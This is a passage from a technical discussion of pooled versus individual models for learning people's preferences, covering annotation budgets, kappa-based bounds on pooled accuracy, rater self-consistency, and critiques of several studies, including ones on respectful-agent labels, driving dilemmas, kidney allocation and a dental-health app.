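Suppose 21 people label 30 episodes each. If they all label the same 30, the pooled learner gets 21 labels per episode. Averaging them removes most of the noise from misclicks and inattention, but the model still has only 30 episodes to learn from. If each person labels a different 30, it gets 630 episodes with one label each. For a complex model, pooling can fail if too many of the labels are for the same episodes. For example, 630 answers can determine 100 weights only if they cover at least 100 sufficiently different episodes.

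The bound by Barreto and colleagues assumes that raters judge different items, because each rater receives a separate random draw of questions. Suppose that 0.05 of the within-person variance of 0.20 comes from differences between episodes, since some strike nearly everyone as more respectful than others. If 1,000 people each judge a different episode, the variance of the population average is 0.00025, as before. If they all judge the same episode, the variance is about 0.05, or 200 times as large, because the result depends on which episode the designer picked. With 20 people giving 50 answers each, using the same 50 episodes for everyone raises the variance only from 0.0027 to 0.0037.

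Experiments on training mostly favour labelling more distinct items over collecting more labels for each. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, found that with a fixed budget and plenty of unlabelled images, it was best to label as many images as possible once each, if the workers were good enough. Their method estimates each worker's reliability by comparing their labels with the model's predictions, then retrains the model using these estimates. This works for images because each has a correct label. With preferences, the same method could mistake a person with unusual tastes for a careless one.

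Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, compared two ways of using 50,000 labels on pairs of chatbot responses. One model trained on 50,000 pairs with one label each, and the other on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. Both started from Gemma-2-9B, a small Google language model. The model trained on more pairs matched the majority's choice 87% of the time, compared with 83% for the other, and Li and colleagues credit the variety of prompts. But the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of variety, because the two conditions also used different training methods. All the labels came from a language model playing random personas. When the researchers started from Qwen-2.5-7B instead and changed the reward used in training, the model trained on more pairs estimated the share of people preferring each response slightly less accurately than the one trained on ten labels per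 pair.

Repeated labels on one item are useful, but their value falls quickly. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, predicted how a held-out annotator would label the emotion in a line of dialogue. Across three datasets, revealing a second additional annotator's label improved the prediction only 32–38% as much as revealing the first.

Evaluating models can instead favor more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, using fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each can make comparisons between two models more reproducible. The best number of ratings per item also depends on the measure. In the batched toxicity data of Pandita and colleagues, the smallest budgets that detected a difference in accuracy used one rating per comment, while measures that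 compare the full spread of ratings needed 4 to 40.

Disagreement is also hard to measure when everyone labels different items. If one person calls 70% of their episodes respectful and another calls 40% of theirs respectful, they may have different standards or may have seen different behaviour. A model can adjust for the episodes, but any mistake in the adjustment looks like disagreement. Shared items avoid this problem because both people judge the same behaviour. Two people who label the same episode differently may still hold the same view, since either might answer differently on another day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* measures how consistently each person answers by showing participants some scenarios more than once.

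### A design that allows both

A researcher can combine these designs within one budget of answers. With 20 people and 50 answers each, everyone could judge the same 10 episodes, judge five of those again later, and spend the other 35 answers on episodes that nobody else sees. This covers 710 distinct episodes, compared with 50 if everyone sees the same ones and 1,000 if no two people share any. The researcher can compare all 190 pairs of people on the shared episodes, and use the repeats to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from individuals answering inconsistently. The shared episodes should be drawn at random from the same pool as the rest, because a set chosen for controversy would exaggerate disagreement. Putting the repeats in a separate session would keep a passing mood from making people look more consistent than they are.

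The design is useful only if the published data keep the following details:

| What to record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| An anonymous number for each rater | Fitting individual learners and estimating the within-person correlation |
| An identifier for each item | Finding items that several people judged |
| Each answer, before any majority vote | Measuring disagreement on shared items |
| The session and order of each answer | Identifying repeats and checking for effects of mood or fatigue |
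| The batch, if groups of raters received different sets of items | Separating differences between groups from differences between their items |

Existing datasets often lack these records. Pandita and colleagues write that standard evaluations collect three to five ratings per item and have no persistent rater identifiers. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of why annotators' labels vary, found no batch identifiers in the datasets it examined and notes that reconstructing the batches may not be easy.

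## Measuring how far people agree

The crossover point depends on the between-person variance $V$, but a dataset contains answers, not true preferences. Researchers therefore usually report how often people agree, and different measures of agreement can give very different impressions of the same answers. Suppose five people judge whether the agent behaved respectfully in the same six episodes:

| Episode | A | B | C | D | E | Pairs that agree |
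|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 6 of 10 |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes | yes | 4 of 10 |
| 5 | no | no | no | no | yes | 6 of 10 |
| 6 | no | no | no | no | no | 10 of 10 |

### Raw agreement and Fleiss' kappa

Raw pairwise agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen people gave the same label to a randomly chosen episode. Here it is 40 of 60 pairs, or 67%. That is only 17 percentage points above the 50% expected if people labeled by tossing coins.

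Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. If $P_o$ is the raw agreement and $q$ is the overall share of yes labels, then

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

$P_e$ is the agreement expected from people who use the labels at these overall rates but ignore the episodes. Half of the 30 labels are yes, so $P_e = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.33$. Agreement among the five people is a third of the way from chance to perfect.

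The correction for chance agreement makes kappa sensitive to how common each label is. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language-model judges had a raw agreement of 84.3% on whether retrieved documents supported a response's claims, but their kappa was comparatively low because 86% of the responses were "fully supported". If there were only two labels, in those proportions, chance agreement would be 76% and kappa would be 0.35. If the two labels were equally common, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.69. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it makes kappas hard to compare between tasks with different label frequencies.

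### Who disagrees, and about what

Majority-vote accuracy shows who disagrees, which neither of the other two measures does. It is the share of items on which a person's label matches the majority's. In the table, it is 100% for A, B and C, 67% for D and 33% for E. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classifies anyone below 50% as a minority user, since even random answers would match the majority about half the time.

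Kappa can be high even when one person disagrees with everyone else. If 20 people always agree and one always gives the opposite label, kappa is 0.81 when the labels are equally common, but the dissenter's majority-vote accuracy is zero. Small panels inflate majority-vote accuracy because each person's own vote helps to decide the majority. Three people who chose labels by tossing coins would each match their panel's majority 75% of the time.

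Another measure is the share of items on which anyone dissents, which is four of six in the table. It treats one dissenter the same as an even split, and it rises with the size of the panel. If each person independently departs from the usual answer 5% of the time, a panel of three has some dissent on 14% of items and a panel of 21 on 66%. Dong and colleagues therefore also count the items on which at least 30% of people depart from the majority. Episodes 3 and 4 in the table meet that threshold.

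People can also agree on a label for different reasons. The Jaccard coefficient measures how much the features two people say they use overlap. It is the number of features both mention divided by the number that either mentions. If one person considers only orchard boundaries and another considers boundaries and six other features, their overlap is 1/7, or 0.14. Blair and colleagues identified 12 features in participants' conversations about respectful behaviour, and nine in a study of dilemmas facing a self-driving car. The average overlap between pairs of participants was 0.357 for respect and 0.464 for driving.

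This coefficient does not account for how much weight each feature gets or whether a person counts it for or against the agent, so two people with identical lists can disagree on every episode. People with no features in common can also give identical labels if their features always occur together. The coefficient is not corrected for chance either. Two people who each picked six of 12 features at random would have an average overlap of about 0.35.

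### What kappa implies for a pooled learner

A pooled learner makes one prediction per item, so disagreement limits its accuracy even with unlimited data. Kappa gives a range for that limit. Let $p_i$ be the share of a large panel that says yes to item $i$, and let $a_i = |2p_i - 1|$ be the majority's lead, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. Two randomly chosen panel members agree on the item with probability $(1+a_i^2)/2$. The best single prediction is the majority's label, which matches a random member's label with probability $(1+a_i)/2$.

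When the two labels are equally common overall, $\kappa = 2P_o - 1$, which is the average of $a_i^2$. Each $a_i$ lies between 0 and 1, so its average is at least the average of its square, $\kappa$. It is also at most $\sqrt{\kappa}$, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Therefore

$$\frac{1+\kappa}{2} \;\le\; \text{best pooled accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}.$$

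Blair and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.336 for respect and 0.460 for driving. If the labels were equally common, these values would limit a pooled learner's accuracy to somewhere between 67% and 79% for respect, and between 73% and 84% for driving. The limit for respect is 67% if people are unanimous on about a third of the items and evenly split on the rest, and 79% if every item has a 79–21 split. Both cases give the same kappa, so telling them apart requires the votes on each item.

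These figures are for a large panel. If the panel is made up of the people being predicted, each person's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises the ranges slightly, to 68–80% for the 21 participants in the respect study and 76–86% for the nine in the driving study.

The labels in the respect study were not equally common, so Blair and colleagues scored its models by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the yes and no labels. A similar bound holds for this score at any class balance. In a large panel, kappa equals the variance of $p_i$ divided by $q(1-q)$. The best rule for balanced accuracy predicts yes whenever an item's share of yes votes exceeds the overall share $q$, and it scores

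$$\frac12 + \frac{\mathbb{E}|p_i - q|}{4q(1-q)} \;\ge\; \frac12 + \frac{\mathbb{E}(p_i-q)^2}{4q(1-q)} \;=\; \frac12 + \frac{\kappa}{4}.$$

The inequality holds because a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square. If kappa is 0.336, some single set of predictions must therefore reach a balanced accuracy of at least 58%, and if kappa is 0.460, at least about 62%. These figures are for everyone's answers scored together. Scoring each person separately and averaging the results can give somewhat different figures if some people say yes much more often than others.

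The bound describes a learner that knows how the panel would split on each item. A real learner has to predict the split from the item's features, and may do worse. If a pooled learner scores well below the bound, disagreement alone cannot explain the result. Too little data, an unsuitable model or a flaw in training may also be lowering the score.

### Disagreement and inconsistency

Low agreement can come from inattention, ambiguous items, or people answering differently from one day to the next, as well as from differences in preference. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separate these sources with a statistical model that has terms for how each person interprets an item, how ambiguous the item is for everyone, each person's general tendencies, and momentary lapses.

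Only stable differences between people create pooling bias. If everyone has the same 79% chance of saying yes to an episode, two people will often disagree, but the pooled estimate of 79% is right for both. This disagreement is noise and adds nothing to $V$.

As in the earlier coin example, asking the same person the same question again can separate the two. If a person's answers on separate occasions are independent given their underlying chance of saying yes, then half the gap between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with one another equals the variance in that chance between people, averaged over items. If the gap is zero, there are no individual differences to learn.

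Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items in each of four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. On whether a text was offensive, two people agreed 68.3% of the time, and a person agreed with their own earlier label 74.4% of the time. Half the gap between these rates estimates how much people vary in their chance of calling the same text offensive. This gives a variance of 0.03, which means a person's chance typically differed from the average by about 17 percentage points. Such differences between people explain only about a fifth of the 31.7% disagreement between them, and each person's own inconsistency explains the rest. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed about.

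Moral choices can be far more stable. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney and repeated six of the choices up to 20 times over two weeks. One choice split the 52 participants 53% to 47%, so two people agreed about half the time. The reported consistency scores imply that two answers from the same person matched about 80% of the time. Stable differences between people therefore explain roughly 60% of the disagreement on this choice.

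People may answer inconsistently because a choice is close, not only because they are careless. When the same choice was repeated, answers that went against a person's usual pick took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others. People were also less consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients were close in priority, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Judgements of chatbot responses show a similar pattern. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They picked the same side in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called one response much better, but only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

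*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how people want robots to behave, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and gives more weight to participants who answer them consistently. This reduces the influence of careless participants, but also of those who find the choices difficult.

If repeated questions come too soon, people may remember their first answer, and if they come much later, people may have changed their minds. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, gave 404 people repeated choices about kidney allocation over three to five sessions, and answers changed 6–20% of the time on average. Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, which could reflect either fatigue or a clearer view of what mattered to them, and their choices alone were not enough to tell which. Individual neural networks had an error rate 16 points higher for the least stable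 group than for the most stable one, so a personal model helps less when the person has no steady preference for it to learn.

A stable difference between people can also come from a repeated mistake. Chew and colleagues give the example of two people who both consider sarcasm offensive, one of whom regularly fails to notice it. That person would keep giving the same wrong label, and an individual learner would reproduce it. Asking people to review their own earlier labels can help reveal such mistakes. Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, then reviewed their labels two months later. Errors varied more between items than between annotators when an error meant departing from the consensus, but nearly all the variation was between annotators when it meant a label that the annotator later rejected. How much disagreement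 seems personal therefore depends partly on what counts as an error.

Blair and colleagues attribute the low agreement about respect to fundamental differences in values "rather than noise". Participants described different criteria, which supports this reading. But the study does not report asking participants the same question twice, so its kappa cannot show how much of the disagreement was stable.

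Researchers rarely report whether people agree with themselves when asked the same question again. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that did so among more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. They hoped to combine this measure with agreement between people to distinguish ambiguous items from matters of opinion, but the measures did not match experts' classifications. Agreement among the experts was also low, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47.

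### Room for personalization

Dong and colleagues use "room for personalization" to mean the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and individual users' consistency, which is the most that a personal model could gain. If the best pooled prediction is right 70% of the time and people make their own usual choice 85% of the time, the room is 15 percentage points. Even a model that knew each person perfectly would get the remaining 15% of answers wrong.

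The kidney choices show how much the possible gain from modelling people individually can vary within one task. In the table below, the best pooled accuracy is the share of answers favouring the more popular patient. Consistency is how often each person chose the patient they themselves usually chose.

| Choice | Best pooled accuracy | Consistency | Room for personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-unanimous | 99.2% | 99.0% | none |
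| Clear majority | 71.9% | 87.9% | 16.0 points |
| Smaller majority | 63.2% | 85.8% | 22.6 points |
| Almost even | 52.9% | 86.4% | 33.5 points |

Consistency is similar for the three contested choices, so the room depends mainly on how evenly people are divided. The consistency scores are slightly too high because each person's usual choice is worked out from the same choices being scored. Someone who made 20 choices by tossing a coin would score 59% on average, rather than 50%.

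Two answers per person give a less direct estimate of the ceiling. Someone who picks the same option 90% of the time will give matching answers 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), but a model that always predicts their usual choice is right 90% of the time. A personal model's accuracy can therefore exceed the person's self-agreement. By the same reasoning as for kappa, the 74.4% self-agreement on offensive texts puts the personal ceiling between 74% and 85%, and the 68.3% agreement between people puts the best pooled accuracy between 68% and 80%. These ranges overlap, so the room for a personal model to improve on a pooled one could be anywhere from very small to about 17 points.

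Measuring consistency by comparing fitted models is even harder. Boerstler and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to separate sessions of about 60 choices each. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 82.7% of all possible choices, while models of different people, each fitted to all of a person's sessions, agreed on 77.7%. But even for simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error, models from different sessions agreed on only 89.3%, so some of the apparent inconsistency came from fitting a model to so few answers. The models of different people had less of this error because they used more data, so the five-point gap probably understates how much people differed.

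### Why no kappa threshold settles whether to pool

Researchers often interpret kappa using the labels in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Blair and colleagues use these labels when they call agreement fair for respect and moderate for driving.

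Landis and Koch called their kappa bands "clearly arbitrary". They offered them as benchmarks for a single example, in which two neurologists classified patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists gave the same diagnosis to 43% of the patients from Winnipeg (a kappa of 0.21) and 48% of those from New Orleans (0.30). The example does not concern whether to train one model or several. According to *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a systematic review, most studies in that field still use the bands.

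A stricter convention in computational linguistics accepts data with a kappa above 0.8. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta tested it by simulating data with known true labels, adding errors to the labels and training a neural network on the result. When the errors were random, the network learned the true pattern well even at very low kappas. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Tests against the same annotator's labels then overstated the network's accuracy, in some cases even with a kappa above 0.8. Reidsma and Carletta conclude that no single threshold can work, because the form of the disagreement matters as well as the amount.

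Kappa alone also doesn't determine whether pooling is better. A kappa of 0.336, which counts as "fair" agreement, can come from people who all share a 79% chance of giving the usual answer to each item. Then $V$ is zero, and pooling is better however many answers each person gives. The same kappa can come from people who never change their answers, with a different 21% dissenting on each item. A perfect personal model would then be right every time, while the best pooled model would be right 79% of the time.

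Even when $V$ is known, the choice between a pooled and an individual learner depends on the model and on how many answers each person gives. In the earlier example, the crossover was 24 answers per person for the one-parameter model and 238 for the ten-parameter model. With 30 answers from each person, the individual learner would therefore be better for the one-parameter model and the pooled learner for the ten-parameter model. A kappa calculated from those answers would be the same for both models.

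## Experiments that trained both learners on the same participants

The crossover formulas can be tested directly by training both learners on the same people's answers and comparing how well they predict. Blair and colleagues did this twice, with judgements of respectful behaviour and with dilemmas facing a self-driving car. They conclude that individual models do better where people disagree and pooled models where people agree. Their results support this only in part, and the clearest result concerns model complexity rather than the level of agreement.

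### Two studies with up to 30 answers each

In the respect study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo first discussed the blue agent's behaviour with a language model, for 16 minutes on average, and then all labelled the same 50 episodes as respectful or not. In the driving study, nine people had a similar conversation about a car with failed brakes, and then decided in 50 dilemmas whether the car should stay on course or swerve. The people or animals in the car's path differed in number, age and species, and in whether they were crossing legally.

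Blair, Larson and Law (2024) describe the networks in more detail in an earlier version of the paper, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*. They trained on 30 of each person's 50 answers and tested on the other 20. In the respect study, they used a small neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units. Its input was a set of grids marking where the agents, apples and garbage were at each step. In the driving study, the same kind of network received 26 numbers per dilemma, such as the difference in how many characters the two outcomes put at risk. They also trained convolutional networks, a type designed for images, on pictures of the same dilemmas.

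For each type of input, they trained one network per person and one on everyone's answers, gradually increasing the number of answers. The resulting learning curves show accuracy against answers per person. The table gives the accuracy at 30 answers per person, where each curve ends, with 95% intervals from resampling the participants. The last column is a rough calculation from those intervals that treats the two scores as independent.

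| Study and input | Individual | Pooled | Individual minus pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect, grid positions | 59% (53–65) | 48% (46–50) | 11 points (5 to 17) |
| Driving, 26 numbers | 79% (74–84) | 77% (75–78) | 2 points (−3 to 7) |
| Driving, pictures | 67% (61–73) | 77% (70–83) | −10 points (−19 to −1) |

The respect scores are balanced accuracies, while the driving scores are ordinary accuracies. Resampling participants shows how much the averages depend on who took part, but not how much they depend on which 20 scenarios were in the test. The driving intervals are probably also too narrow because they are based on only nine people.

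### Numbers and pictures in the driving study

Blair and colleagues write that pooled models outperformed individual ones in the driving study. Among the networks that used pictures, the pooled ones did score higher, although the pooled and individual intervals overlap between 70% and 73%. Among the simpler networks at 30 answers, the individual ones scored 2 points higher, a gap well within the margin of error.

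Comparing the two types of input is more informative than comparing the two studies, because the people, dilemmas and answers stay the same. Agreement between people therefore cannot explain any of the difference. When the input changed from numbers to pictures, the individual networks lost 12 points and the pooled network lost none. The crossover formula predicts this for a model that needs more data, provided that the extra things it must learn, such as what a pedestrian looks like, are the same for everyone.

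The architecture changed along with the input, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the input. The individual picture networks may also have had too little training rather than too little data. If all the networks made the same number of passes through their data, the pooled one took nine times as many training steps. Training the individual networks for nine times as many passes would show how much this matters.

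Both pooled networks scored 77%, near the bottom of the 76–86% range estimated from kappa for the best pooled accuracy on this panel. Disagreement among the nine participants may therefore already have been limiting these networks, and if so, more answers from the same people would have helped little. Disagreement didn't limit the individual networks, which might have kept improving, but the curves stop at 30 answers.

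### A pooled score no better than chance

In the respect study, the pooled network had 630 answers and still did no better than guessing. Blair and colleagues argue in the 2024 version that the differences between participants therefore cannot be noise, which more data would have averaged out. But disagreement alone cannot explain such a low score. With a kappa of 0.336, some single set of predictions must reach a balanced accuracy of at least 58%. (The 2024 discussion gives the kappa as 0.23 at one point, although the results give 0.336. Even 0.23 would imply at least 56%.)

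Class imbalance is a likely part of the explanation. The 2024 version describes the imbalance as high, and a network trained to minimise its ordinary error can do well on unbalanced data by nearly always predicting the more common label. Suppose everyone calls 60% of the episodes respectful, and 55% of people call each of the remaining episodes respectful. Then 82% of all labels are "respectful" and kappa is 0.33, almost the same as in the study.

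A pooled network that estimated these shares exactly, and predicted "respectful" whenever the share exceeded 50%, would give that label to every episode. Its ordinary accuracy would be 82%, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50% because it would get every "disrespectful" label wrong. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 80% would increase its balanced accuracy to 87% without any new data. With a kappa of 0.336, a pooled network can fail this way whenever one label makes up at least about 75% of the answers.

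Individual networks are less prone to this problem. In this example, someone who objects to all the contested episodes calls 40% of episodes disrespectful. A network trained only on that person's answers must learn to distinguish the two kinds of episode to fit those answers well.

The narrow interval around the pooled score also suggests that the network predicted one label almost every time. If the network always predicts the same label for a participant, its balanced accuracy for that participant is exactly 50%, whatever their views. The published intervals imply that the pooled network's scores typically varied by about 5 points between participants, compared with about 14 for the individual networks. Moving the cut-off or giving the rarer label more weight in training would test this explanation.

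The network may also have been poorly suited to the task. An episode of 30 steps, with three 6×6 grids per step, contains 3,240 numbers, and connecting them all to 32 hidden units takes more than 100,000 weights. Many of the 12 features that participants mentioned depend on the order of events, such as whether the agent picked up garbage before eating an apple or entered an orchard while its owner was away. The network would have had to learn to detect these sequences from raw positions.

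The individual networks used the same input and still reached 59%, so the encoding cannot be the whole problem. But 59% is only 9 points above chance. The individual networks did better than this particular pooled network, which is weaker evidence for personal models than beating a well-trained pooled network would be.

### Twenty-one labels for each episode

All the participants labelled the same 50 scenarios, so the pooled network had less to learn from than the number of answers suggests. Blair and colleagues refer to "the 20 scenarios" left out of training, which suggests that everyone had the same training set. If so, the 630 answers in the respect study covered only 30 scenarios, and pooling gave the network 20 more opinions on each scenario but no new behaviour. Giving each person different scenarios would have been a much better test of whether other people's data can make up for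 a shortage of one's own.

If each person instead had their own random selection of 30 training episodes from the same 50, any episode in one person's test would have been in the training data of about 12 of the other 20 participants. The pooled network could then have learned how most people labelled that episode, an unusual advantage that would make a chance-level score even harder to explain. A shared training set therefore seems more likely.

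The pooled picture network in the driving study gained 10 points even though it probably trained on only 30 distinct pictures. That gain came from having nine opinions on each picture, from the extra training steps, or from both. The gain might well have been larger if each person had judged different dilemmas.

### Changing the raters while keeping the task

People agreed more about driving than about respect, but the two studies also differed in their tasks, inputs, scoring and number of participants. Comparing them could not show that agreement caused the difference in results, even if both pooled networks had trained perfectly.

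A better test keeps the items and the method the same and changes only the people. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, comes close to this with two samples of artwork ratings. In one, 553 people rated a large collection of paintings. In the other, 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, rated 2,345 works from the same collection. Higashi compared a population model, which predicts the same ratings for everyone, with a form of partial pooling that adjusts the weights of shared features for each person.

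With 100 ratings per person, the personal adjustment raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings from 0.43 to 0.55 in the larger sample, but only from 0.47 to 0.50 among the students. Sample size explains little of this difference, because the gain was still 0.09 when Higashi cut the larger sample to 129 people with 227 ratings each. So how much a personal model helps can depend on who is rating, even when the items are the same. This supports the general idea behind Blair and colleagues' conclusion. However, Higashi cautions that the samples also differ in culture, age, recruitment and rating scale, and that the data cannot show which of these matters.

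The same work also compares close equivalents of an individual and a pooled learner. In a dataset of 1,682 people, each person repeatedly arranged faces on a screen so that those with similar personalities were close together. Higashi used 70% of each person's trials to predict the distances between faces in the rest. The correlation with the held-out distances was 0.295 for other people's average arrangement, 0.309 for the person's own earlier arrangements, and 0.338 for partial pooling. This pattern is expected near the crossover, where the two simple learners do about equally well and a compromise can beat both.

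### A language model in place of other people's answers

Blair and colleagues designed their studies mainly to test a personal model built from the conversations that participants had before labelling. This model is an individual learner because it doesn't use other participants' answers, but it needs far fewer examples than a network trained from scratch.

The system first sorts a large pool of episodes into clusters and picks the most typical episode from each to get varied examples. The participant explains in a few sentences whether the agent behaved respectfully in each example. A language model then guesses which features the participant is relying on and suggests others, such as whether the agent helps to pick up garbage. The participant responds and can revise the earlier explanations. Seven of the 21 people in the respect study and one of the nine in the driving study revised theirs.

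Next, the system looks for an episode that the model finds hard to classify. It calculates the uncertainty as

$$U = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that the language model gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". If they are 0.99 and 0.01, the uncertainty is 0.02, and if they are 0.55 and 0.45, it is 0.90. The participant explains the most uncertain episode, and the explanation joins the rest of the conversation. To label a new episode, the language model receives the whole conversation along with a text version of the episode. Its weights never change.

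In the respect study, this language model reached a balanced accuracy of 68% from four examples, while the individual networks reached 59% from 30 answers. The model had some prior knowledge of what trespassing and littering are and why people might object to them, so it didn't have to learn this from the participant. This knowledge served the same purpose as other people's answers in a pooled learner. It also comes from what other people have written, so the model may be biased towards common views, though the study doesn't measure this.

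The advantage did not appear in the driving study. With six examples, the dialogue model scored 65%, below the 67–79% that the four sets of networks scored with 30 answers. According to a figure caption in the 2024 version, the dialogue model was consistently ahead of the networks in this study, which can be true only for smaller numbers of answers. The simple network's 26 input numbers already described the dilemmas in terms that mattered to participants, so a language model's prior knowledge could add less.

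The dialogue model needed fewer examples but did not save the participants time. An example in the dialogue comes with a written explanation, which can contain much more information than a yes-or-no label but takes longer to give. In the respect study, the conversation lasted 16 minutes on average, while labelling 50 episodes took under 14 minutes. At that rate, 30 labels would take about 8 minutes. In the driving study, the conversation took 18 minutes, and 30 labels would have taken about 7.

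Blair and colleagues credit much of the result to reflection. A baseline language model given participants' explanations without the reflective dialogue scored 59% on respect and 53% on driving. The full system scored 9 points higher on respect (95% interval 5 to 13) and 12 points higher on driving (4 to 27). According to the 2024 version of the paper, the baseline had only what participants wrote before the reflection step. Several participants in the respect study later said that the system's suggestions had changed how they defined respect, and everyone labelled the test episodes after the conversation. Part of the gain may therefore come from the baseline having outdated information, rather than from reflection making people's views easier to learn.

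The order of the tasks may also have affected the networks, because they learned from labels people gave after hearing the language model's suggestions. If those suggestions changed people's criteria, labels collected without the conversation might have shown a different level of agreement.

The 2025 version used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. Blair and colleagues expected their system to improve with better language models, since the method doesn't depend on a particular one. The 68% and 65% are therefore poor guides to how the system would score with a current model.

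### Kidney allocation with hundreds of answers each

*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) compared the learners on choices between kidney patients, with many more answers from each person. It used two datasets from research on such choices, with 30 and 80 participants. The two patients in each choice differed in a few features, such as drinks per day and number of dependants in one dataset, and years waiting and expected years of life gained in the other.

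They kept only people with at least 300 responses and trained on 80% of them, so each individual model had at least about 240 answers to learn from. That is eight times as many as in the networks for respect and driving. They then trained three standard types of classifier both for each person and for the whole group, with these accuracies:

| Classifier | Individual, 30 people | Group, 30 people | Individual, 80 people | Group, 80 people |
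|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 91.9% | 91.5% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Random forest | 91.5% | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Neural network | 91.7% | 90.1% | 88.8% | 87.0% |

The individual models did better in five of the six comparisons, but never by as much as 2 points. Sheraz and colleagues conclude that individual models consistently outperformed group models in both datasets, but with XGBoost in the larger dataset, the group model was about 1 point better. That result is an exception to their conclusion even though they report a highly significant difference for XGBoost in both datasets.

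A small advantage for the individual models is plausible. With only a few patient features, 240 answers should be enough for many people's individual models to beat a pooled one, but a single model already gets about 90% right, which leaves little room for improvement. The group model is also not strictly a pooled learner, because its inputs include each participant's age, politics, religion, city and economic status, as well as the time of each answer. Among 30 people, a few of these details may identify someone, and a decision tree could then learn rules that apply only to that person. A group model without these inputs might have fallen further behind.

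The test could also favour the individual models. About a tenth of the choices in each session were repeated in other sessions. If the random split put a person's answers to the same choice in both the training and test sets, an individual model could score well there by memorising them. The split also put answers from the same session in both sets, so any passing mood would count as part of a person's preferences. Holding out whole sessions and excluding repeated choices from the test would give a cleaner comparison.

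Sheraz and colleagues also gave the group model a measure of how consistently each participant answered repeated questions. This raised or lowered its accuracy by less than 1 point. Consistency can indicate how far to trust a prediction about someone, but not which patient they prefer.

### Pooling in a dental-health trial

The designers of Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth, also had to choose between one shared model and many separate ones. The app learns how people respond to prompts, not what they prefer, but the statistical problem is similar. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which an algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each participant a prompt. A sensor in the toothbrush measured how well they then brushed, in seconds. Each person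 took part for 70 days, giving 140 decisions per person.

The algorithm fitted a single model to all the participants' data and updated it once a week. Trella and colleagues expected people to respond differently, but chose full pooling because brushing times were so noisy. In the trial data, a person's brushing time had an average variance of about 3,900, or a standard deviation of 62 seconds. If the app sent prompts at half of the 140 decision times, an estimate of one person's response to the prompts, based only on their own data, would have a standard error of about 10 seconds even on the last day. Pooling data from the 72 participants with usable data would reduce the standard error to just over 1 second for the average response.

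This simplified calculation ignores circumstances such as the time of day. It implies that, throughout the trial, the pooled estimate would be more accurate unless people's true responses typically differed from the average by more than about 10 seconds. A separate model for each person would also have had almost no data in the first weeks. New participants joined about every two weeks, and pooling let the later ones benefit immediately from what the algorithm had learned from the earlier ones.

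After the trial, Trella and colleagues built a simulated version of each of the 72 participants and reran the trial 500 times with each approach. Brushing quality averaged 69.72 seconds with full pooling and 69.38 with no pooling. Each figure had a standard error of 0.05, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance in the simulation, but it is only a third of a second. At the 25th percentile of participants, the results were 43.05 seconds with full pooling and 43.02 without, with standard errors of 0.09, so pooling had no detectable effect on people who brushed poorly.

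However, the simulation could not have revealed the most serious harm that pooling might do. Trella and colleagues considered it nonsensical for a prompt to make brushing worse, so they built simulated participants whom a prompt could only help or leave unaffected. If prompts annoy some real people enough that they brush less, a pooled algorithm could keep prompting them because prompts help most others, whereas a personal one could eventually learn to stop. Because data on each person were sparse, the method for fitting the simulated participants also pulled their responses to prompts towards zero, which probably made them more alike than the real participants. Both choices make pooling look safer than it might be in practice.

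## What a pooled model learns when people disagree

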